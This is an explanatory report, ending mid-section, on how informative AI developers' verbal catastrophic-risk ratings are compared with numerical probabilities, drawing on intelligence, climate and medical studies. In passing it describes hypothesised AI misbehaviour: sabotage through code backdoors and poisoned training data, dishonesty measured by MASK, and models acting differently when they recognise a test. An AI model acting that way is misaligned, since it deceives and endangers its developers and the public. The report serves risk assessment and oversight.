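# How informative are AI developers' verbal safety statements compared with numerical risk estimates?

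## What AI developers say about the risk of their models

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the catastrophes those models might cause or help to cause, such as a biological attack or the escape of an AI system from its developer's control. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when a model has them. A system card comes out with each new model and contains its test results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from all its models, taking their safeguards into account.

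METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

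Developers mostly state their conclusions about catastrophic risk in words such as "low". Percentages come mainly from individuals and outside researchers, and often refer to a different event. Readers need to know what "very low" and "10%" each refer to before they can judge which is more informative.

### Five kinds of statement

Published statements about risk fall into five kinds.

- A verbal rating is a developer's overall judgement of a risk in words. Since August 2026 Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend.
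- A threshold finding is a statement that a model has or has not reached a capability level defined in the developer's framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a tentative one: METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
- A "cannot rule out" statement means that the evidence is too weak to exclude a dangerous capability. Reuters reported one in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.
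- A measured result is a number obtained by testing models. METR found that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.
- A numerical risk estimate is a probability, rate or expected loss for a defined harmful event over a defined period. The best-known figures only partly qualify. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The event is clear enough, but the headline figure has no date attached.

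It is easy to confuse statements about capability thresholds with ratings of risk. A threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas a risk rating also depends on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but still thought the models might have crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because a highly capable model under tight control may pose little risk. Risk can also grow while a model stays below every threshold, because far more people use it or a safeguard fails.

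### Probability, expected harm and the likelihood ratio

Suppose that an accident would kill a million people, and that its probability in any one year is either 1 in 100 (high risk) or 1 in 10,000 (low risk). Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, which is 10,000 deaths a year if the risk is high and 100 if it is low. These are averages, and in almost every year nobody would die. A reader who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high would estimate the expected harm at 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090 deaths a year.

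Now the developer publishes the word "low". How much the reader should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is low. Suppose this developer would write "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 60% of cases where it is high. The ratio is then 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio gives 2 to 27, a probability of about 7% that the risk is high. Expected harm falls to roughly 780 deaths a year.

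A stricter developer would write "low" in only 9% of the high-risk cases. The ratio would then be one tenth, the probability of high risk would drop to about 1.1%, and expected harm would drop to about 210, even though the published word is the same. If the ratio were 1, the reader would learn nothing from the word.

"Low risk" can mean that a harmful event is improbable, or that its expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes both kinds of claim. It argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", which is a claim about probability, and that the "expected harm" from misalignment the company already knows about is low.

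Percentages in safety statements can be mistaken for risk estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 uses the phrase "50%+ proportional increase" to describe the kinds of sabotage by an AI model that it prioritizes, which are those that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The size of that increase depends on the starting probability. A probability of 1 in 100 would rise to 1.5 in 100, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 1.5 in 10,000. Anthropic infers that the expected harm from sabotage on this scale would be about half that of the catastrophes themselves. The inference is correct for this hypothetical case, but it doesn't show how likely sabotage is.

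### What a complete risk statement specifies

A complete risk statement specifies the harmful event and its severity, the models and time period it covers, the safeguards it assumes, whether the risk is marginal or absolute, and how confident the assessor is. Marginal risk, in Anthropic's usage, is the risk one developer adds to the risk from all the others. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully call its marginal risk small even when the absolute risk is large.

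Anthropic's February report opens with a summary table that ends in four verbal ratings. In condensed form:

| Threat | Harm described | Main models analysed | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or, combined with dangerous goals of its own, leads to catastrophe | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
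| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to such weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups make and use new weapons, with damage potentially far beyond that of COVID-19 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

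The models are specified more clearly than any other item. Anthropic names them in every column of its table and says the assessment as a whole covers all its models, including those it runs only internally.

Readers learn what kind of event might occur but, except for novel weapons, not how severe it would have to be. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and does not adopt a statutory definition. California's definition, which xAI (2025) reproduces in its framework, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. "Very low" is a much stronger assurance if it refers to an incident with 51 casualties than if it refers to the collapse of global systems.

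The table gives no time period for its ratings. Anthropic planned a new report every three to six months, so each rating may hold only until the next. Even then, the reader cannot tell whether a rating covers sabotage in March 2026 that could do damage years later. The sabotage pathways that Anthropic analyses include backdoors in computer code and poisoned training data, both meant to help future misaligned models.

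The table has a row for safeguards, which for non-novel weapons lists classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, vetting of users who are exempt from them, bug bounties, and protection against theft of the model. It does not show how much the rating depends on each of these working as described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges. The February rating of "very low" falls within that period. These users were contractors, so the lapse does not prove that the rating was wrong, but the table did not mention this large gap in a safeguard it listed.

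Anthropic says in the introduction that it will address both marginal and absolute risk for each threat, but its table has a single rating per threat and does not specify which kind of risk it describes. The distinction matters for other developers too, because Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively over time.

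The report indicates how confident its assessments are only once, when it mentions "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons. "Not negligible" only means that the risk should not be rounded down to zero. The report describes the risk from automated research only as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the rating, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed without evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. Readers could not have known from the phrase "very low" how weak the report's evidence was.

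### Test scores as limits on risk

The framework that xAI published at the end of 2025 is a rare case of a developer setting numerical limits on what it would accept. (The company has used the name SpaceXAI since July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).) It set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model. The first required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a test set that xAI had developed with SecureBio. The second required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

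Neither limit is a level of risk. Estimating the yearly probability of a biological attack from the answer rate would require knowing how many people try to use the model for that purpose, how often a persistent user gets through, how much the answers add to what is available elsewhere, and how many of these people go on to build and use a weapon. Persistence alone can make a large difference. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, a user who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be far lower or higher. If nobody with the means to build a weapon ever asks, a model with the same 5% answer rate poses almost no risk.

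The MASK limit is even less directly related to catastrophe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier document with the same limit, says that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That slightly overstates the problem, since xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely, and an effect in that direction is plausible. But no one has published a way to convert a MASK score into a probability of losing control, and a limit that lets a model lie in 49% of test cases is hard to defend as cautious. xAI also acknowledged that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

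xAI (2026) has since replaced this framework with a version effective from 30 June 2026, and both limits are gone. The company now writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk, but it publishes no estimates, and it calls the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios difficult to predict directly. Outsiders have lost something by the change. The old numbers were poor measures of risk, but anyone with access to the model could run MASK and see whether xAI had kept to its own limit.

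### How rare numbers are in official documents

The broadest evidence on this point comes from a study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations and their reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

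One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on these criteria. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues distinguish a tolerance from an indicator, which is a measurable proxy for the level of risk or the strength of a safeguard. They expect a company to use risk modelling to show why meeting the indicator keeps the risk within the tolerance. xAI's two limits were indicators, but xAI stated no tolerance and provided no such modelling.

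The study's authors acknowledge most of its limits. They scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what companies do, and they scored whether a commitment was present, with little regard to its quality. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper led by one of the authors, Siméon Campos. A precise condition in words could also have earned points on tolerance, so a low score does not simply measure the absence of numbers. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, against 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing the risk of advanced AI may still be in development. If so, companies leave out probabilities partly because nobody yet knows how to produce good ones.

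Developers have revised several frameworks since the study but have not obviously moved towards numerical estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control into risk tiers, which rank risks without specifying how much they differ. Anthropic's August 2026 report divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, which makes the argument clearer, but still expresses their likelihood in words. It concludes that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" from four supporting claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". This inference may well be justified, because separate pieces of evidence can add up, but readers cannot check it by calculation without probabilities.

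The publications of October and November 2026 follow the same pattern. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication but redacted nothing. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's redactions did limit how METR could present its more detailed estimates in a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, so the public cannot see some of the figures. METR publicly concluded that the company's rate of improvement had roughly doubled within a year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

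Anthropic also registered to sell shares to the public that autumn. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risk factors. In the filing, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies that go public commonly disclose a long list of risks. A warning that something "could" happen is compatible with almost any probability above zero, so it tells readers less about the probability than calling the risk "very low" would.

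## How much information a word or a number can carry

In information theory, the information content of a statement is the amount by which it reduces the reader's uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers seemed equally likely. If a reader gives several possibilities the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four equally likely possibilities amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one.

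A statement informs its reader only if what it says depends on the truth. The likelihood ratio measures this dependence for a choice between high and low risk, and bits measure it for any number of possible risk levels. Information content differs from precision, which is how finely a statement divides the scale, and from accuracy, which is how close it comes to the truth. "The risk is 3.72%" is precise even if the writer made the figure up. "The risk is between 0% and 100%" is certain to be accurate, but its information content is zero because every reader already knew it.

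### An example with four possible risks

Suppose the yearly probability of some catastrophe is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and a reader thinks all four are equally likely. A fully reliable source that states the number removes all 2 bits of the reader's uncertainty.

Another reliable source uses words, writing "very low" for any of the first three values and "low" for 10%. A reader who sees "low" knows the value is 10% and gains 2 bits, while one who sees "very low" still has three possibilities, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and gains only 0.42 bits. Since the source will write "very low" three times out of four, the average gain is 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.81 bits.

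Suppose a source states a number that is right only half the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to be any of the other three values. When this source writes "1%", the reader should assign a probability of one half to 1% and one sixth to each alternative. That leaves 1.79 bits of uncertainty, so the number carries only 0.21 bits, about a quarter as much as the reliable words. The number would have to be right about 76% of the time to carry as much information as the words.

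The format therefore sets the maximum information a statement can carry, and the reliability of the source determines how much of that it conveys. An unreliable source would not become more informative by converting its numbers into words, because merging categories can never add information about the risk, however poor the original figures were. If the source that is right half the time converted its numbers into "very low" and "low", the information would fall from 0.21 bits to 0.07.

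Four words with agreed meanings, one for each value, would carry the full 2 bits. But readers often don't know where a writer draws the line between two words. If the line between "very low" and "low" is equally likely to fall after 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the average information drops from 0.81 to 0.54 bits, even if the writer is perfectly reliable.

| Statement | Average information |
|---|---|
| Reliable number | 2 bits |
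| Reliable "very low" or "low", with a known dividing line | 0.81 bits |
| Reliable "very low" or "low", with an unknown dividing line | 0.54 bits |
| Number that is right half the time | 0.21 bits |
| The same unreliable number, converted into words | 0.07 bits |

Bits are an imperfect measure of usefulness because they treat every distinction as equally important. In this example the 10% case accounts for 90% of the expected harm, and the two reliable words separate it from the three lower values. The reader's average estimate of the probability starts at 2.8%, then falls to 0.37% after "very low" or rises to 10% after "low". Someone who only has to decide whether to stop a dangerous project may need no more detail. An insurer, or a regulator who wants to compare the risk with that of a nuclear plant, would need to know which of the three lower values is right.

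### How people read probability words

People can attach very different odds to the same phrase when they haven't agreed on what range it covers. Sherman Kent gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which in March 1951 judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20.

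The board had endorsed a sentence that hid a disagreement among its members. Because they had no single meaning in mind for the phrase, even a careful reader could not have recovered one.

A CIA survey asked analysts and policy officers what odds they attached to common expressions, and found no consensus on "serious possibility". Only 49% of the analysts and 55% of the policy officers gave an answer within ten percentage points of their group's most common one. They agreed much more on "unlikely". About 80% of each group put it within ten points of 20%, which suggests that some common words are clear enough for odds in that range.

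Verbal estimates of probability can fail even when a great deal depends on them. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report took this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

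Anecdotes like these could be unrepresentative, but experiments on climate reports support the same conclusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" as below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as below 1%, with matching terms for high probabilities. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as the panel intends. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

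One group of readers had only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the panel's own range or a narrower one. The panel defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, but the median reading among people with no numbers in the text was 33%. The table made little difference for this term. Of the readers who could consult it, 7.5% gave a range wholly below 10%, compared with 4.6% of those who had no table. Printing the numbers beside the words lowered the median to 17% and, across four terms, reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

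One of the three "very unlikely" sentences used an awkward double negative, saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. The wording could have confused people and pushed their answers towards the middle of the scale. But it probably does not explain the result, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

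A much larger study found the same pattern outside Illinois. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises its results from 25 samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. All participants had the table of definitions, and a randomly chosen half also saw the numerical range in each sentence. Among those who saw the range, 32% of readings of "very unlikely" fit the definition, compared with 16% among those who didn't. About two thirds of the answers were therefore still outside the range even when the sentence included it.

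The panel's definitions may be part of the problem. Budescu argues that its bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are far narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage, and recommends moving the boundaries to where most people would put them. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of those answers fit the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's. This remedy has a serious drawback for rare catastrophes, because a "very unlikely" that matches ordinary usage covers a wider range of probabilities, so more readers agree on its meaning but learn less from it.

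### Why the spread matters most at small probabilities

If a reader takes "likely" to mean 67% when the writer meant 90%, the reader is off by 23 percentage points and will underestimate the expected harm by about a quarter. Misreading a small probability can distort the expected harm much more, even when the gap in percentage points is smaller. Taking "very unlikely" to mean 10% when the writer meant 0.01% is an error of only about 10 points, but it leads the reader to overestimate the expected harm by a factor of 1,000.

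The CIA survey's standard, agreement within ten percentage points, is nearly useless for catastrophic risks, because answers of 0.01% and 10% would count as agreeing. Kent's own remedy was a chart with five verbal gradations. The lowest, "almost certainly not", stood for 7%, give or take 5, and below about 2% the chart had only "impossibility". The IPCC's scale goes lower, but its last term covers everything under 1%, so it can describe both a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in a million.

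Medicine provides the best evidence on how people interpret words for small probabilities, because European drug labels define these words numerically. On those labels, "rare" means a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret such terms. The pooled average estimate for "rare" was 10%, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 7% to 21%. On average, then, people took "rare" to mean a risk 100 times the upper limit of the label definition.

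People also choose different words for the same risk. *Risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which patients picked one of the European terms for a given frequency. Only 24% called a risk of 1 in 4,000 "rare", as the guidelines intend, while 34% called it "uncommon". Almost half called a risk of 1 in 200 "common", though the guidelines class it as "uncommon".

People still overestimate risks when given numbers, but by less than when given words. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report a study of 120 patients on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18% on average, while those who saw the numerical equivalent put it at 2.1%, which was still too high. The misreading can also influence decisions. *Words or numbers?*,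 a meta-analysis, pooled seven comparisons of how risk information affected hypothetical decisions about taking a drug, and found that verbal descriptions had a larger effect than numbers.

In a trial by Yang and colleagues with 339 participants, adding a verbal label to a numerical range led to higher risk estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. This does not contradict the climate experiments, which compared words plus numbers with words alone. Together, the studies suggest that adding a number to a verbal statement helps, but that labelling a number with a word can shift readers' estimates towards the word's everyday meaning. A writer who has a number should therefore make it the main statement.

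None of these studies asked about AI. Regulators and specialists also read developers' risk reports, and they may be better than patients at interpreting such words, but Kent's colleagues were specialists too. The public, the press and the safety community probably don't all have the same probability in mind when they read "very low".

### What rounding costs a forecaster

A verbal scale merges probabilities that a writer might be able to tell apart, even if every reader understands the words perfectly. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

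The researchers scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a verbal category and scored it again. With three categories, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The table shows the average rise in the Brier score, which is the accuracy lost to rounding.

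| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we assess" or "we judge" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven with narrower bands at the ends, the US intelligence terms of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

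Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament. Their average losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good and partly because a few questions inflate the averages. Their median loss was 142% with two categories and 1.7% with the 2015 terms. Still, the forecasters with the most information to convey lost the most when the researchers rounded their forecasts, as the bits example suggests. The limit on how much information a word or number can carry matters little for an unreliable source, because the source has so little information to convey.

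Forecasters could also improve their skill. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team were each associated with a greater ability to make fine distinctions, whereas education and numeracy predicted almost nothing after controlling for forecasting skill. This weakens the objection that only mathematically minded people can give useful numbers.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask anyone to forecast in words, so they could only simulate the loss from using words instead of numbers. Their method also assumes that readers know the midpoint of each category. Real readers also misunderstand the words, so the total loss in practice is probably larger than in the table.

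The scales in the bottom two rows both have seven categories, but they treat rare events differently. The 2015 terms include a narrow band for "remote" chances of 5% or less, while the lowest of seven equal categories runs up to 14%. Narrowing the bands at the ends cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%, so fine distinctions near zero helped them much more than fine distinctions in the middle.

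For everyone else, the evidence on probabilities near zero is mixed. In the lowest category, from 0% to 14%, rounding made forecasters as a whole slightly less accurate on average but slightly more accurate on the median question. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved accuracy both on average and on the median question. Many people who wrote "1%" would have done better with "7%". Extreme numbers from forecasters without proven skill may therefore be worse than a vague word if the reader takes them at face value.

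These results do not extend to risks of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The scores barely change with differences between such small probabilities. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.01% adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, against an average score of 0.153. The logarithmic score could not separate the two, because the researchers had to replace forecasts of zero with 1% to avoid extreme penalties, and other forecasts below 1% would have needed similar treatment. There were also too few questions to test such small probabilities. If all 380 had concerned events with a probability of 0.1%, the expected number of occurrences would have been 0.4, and at 0.01% it would have been 0.04, so most likely none of the events would have happened in either case. The forecasts were short-term as well, made an average of 76 days before the question closed.

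*Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a LessWrong post, argues for measuring forecasting precision in bits instead of steps of probability. This suits rare events, because going from 0.01% to 0.1% multiplies the odds by about ten, while the same percentage-point increase from 50% to 50.09% barely changes them. However, changing the unit does not provide the missing outcomes needed to check the forecasts. The tournament shows that people can make finer judgements about world politics than official vocabularies allow, and that the benefit depends on skill. It cannot show whether anyone has comparable skill in judging the probability of an AI catastrophe.

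### The case for words, and the reply

People who prefer words usually accept that numbers are more precise but object that the precision is unjustified. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend" (quoted by Friedman and colleagues). *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that audiences may take a precise number as a sign of expertise, while verbal expressions make it clear that the judgement is vague. If a developer wrote "0.03%" based on an afternoon's discussion, many readers would trust it more than they should. Budescu and Wallsten (1995) likewise concluded that the standard advice to prefer numbers is "not uniformly correct".

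Words can also help a group publish a joint judgment when its members disagree about the number. Budescu and colleagues say the climate panel chose words because some events were ambiguous and the uncertainties were hard to measure, so experts' probabilities could differ widely. A phrase let the panel bridge these disagreements. Kent's board shows that a shared phrase can also conceal such disagreements, and Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers often disagree more about what the phrase means than the panel's experts disagreed about the science. A quarter of their volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70% in statements where the panel defined it as above 90%.

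The best argument for words is that they can describe the quality of the evidence behind an estimate, which a bare number doesn't show. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in that figure, but they might also give 50% to a proposition they know nothing about. A sentence can explain the difference, as Anthropic did when it called the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty".

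Writers can also confuse how probable a claim is with how good the evidence for it is. Friedman and colleagues point to the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or the evidence. Verbal ratings of AI risk can be ambiguous in the same way, as with the "very low" rating for automated research, which METR accepted despite weak evidence for it.

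Much of this argument does not apply to numerical ranges. A writer who cannot justify "0.03%" may be able to justify "between 0.01% and 1%". In the example with four possible risks, that range excludes just as much as "very low" does, and readers don't have to guess where it ends. A wider range indicates weaker evidence. Budescu and colleagues proposed that the climate panel write "likely (66%–85%)" where experts disagree and "likely (80%–90%)" where they agree more closely. In their experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own, which supports the idea. An honest range for some AI risks might run from 0.001% to 10%. Publishing that range would be uncomfortable, but unlike "low", it would show readers how little the assessor knows.

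A numerical range doesn't show *why* the assessor is uncertain, so it needs a sentence or two of explanation beside it. It also doesn't show what kind of probability the writer has in mind. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics, one treating probability as long-run frequency and the other as degree of belief. On his reading, a term such as "very likely" expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. The same range could therefore have different meanings in two reports. If the event is vague, a range for its probability will be vague too, which is why Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define the event first.

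Sometimes an assessor can't honestly give even a range. Kent reserved the word "possible" for these cases, to mean that something was neither certain nor impossible and that nobody could estimate the odds. He forbade modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". A "cannot rule out" statement about an AI model means much the same thing. Kent wanted "possible" to prompt contingency planning, and he warned that readers would stop responding if they saw it too often for matters of little consequence.

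### Standard terms for AI risk

In 2024 a writer on AI safety proposed that the field adopt the climate panel's terms, especially for risk estimates and writing for the public. The main argument was that many people who dispute AI risk are sincerely confused about what researchers are claiming. Climate scientists had spent three decades refining their vocabulary under hostile scrutiny, and shared terms would make different authors' claims comparable.

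Adopting the panel's scale would improve on undefined words. Suppose a reliable developer in the four-risk example used it and always chose the most specific term. The developer would write "exceptionally unlikely" for 0.01% and 0.1%, "very unlikely" for 1% and "unlikely" for 10%. A reader who knew the scale would gain 1.5 bits on average, nearly twice the 0.81 bits from "very low" and "low". But if the four candidates were 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, the developer would write "exceptionally unlikely" every time, and the reader would learn nothing about which was correct.

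The proposal gives this problem as the strongest reason against using the same terms, since AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities too extreme for the scale to separate. One answer is to add terms for 0.1% and 0.01%, but European drug labels have such terms, and their readers misjudge the probabilities by a factor of 100. The experimental evidence favours the proposal's other answer, that actual numbers become more important at the extremes.

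A reviewer suggested dropping the table of definitions and printing the range or estimate in parentheses after each term. This is better supported than the original plan, because numbers in the sentence helped Budescu's readers interpret "very unlikely", while the table barely did. A developer could write "very low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)", or give the range without the label. It could keep "cannot rule out" for dangers whose odds it cannot estimate. The format would take almost no effort to adopt, though a developer would still need a way to estimate the range.

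## What the ratings "very low" and "low" have told readers

Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models about ten times. Because all the ratings concern the same broad risk, that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe, they show how much readers can learn from a verbal rating and from a change in one. The table omits the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, in which Anthropic repeated its April rating.

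| Published | Main models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low, after a correction from "low" |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
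| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

### Anthropic's reasons for each rating

Anthropic produced the first rating as an exercise. Its policy required a full argument about the risk from misaligned goals once a model crossed a capability threshold, which none had yet done. Anthropic knew of no other developer that had published such an argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, tried one out on Claude Opus 4. They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They didn't think these two points were enough, so they also examined the main routes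 to catastrophe one by one. Anthropic (2025) drew largely on evidence up to 20 August, so the rating was already two months old when readers first saw it.

Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in a sabotage report of 10 February 2026. It gave similar reasons, saying it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic (2026) explains in its published policy history that it wrote this report before its rules required one because confidently ruling out the relevant threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's wider risk report of the same month kept the rating.

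The first change came with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still called the risk "very low" but said it was higher than for previous models. The company added that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

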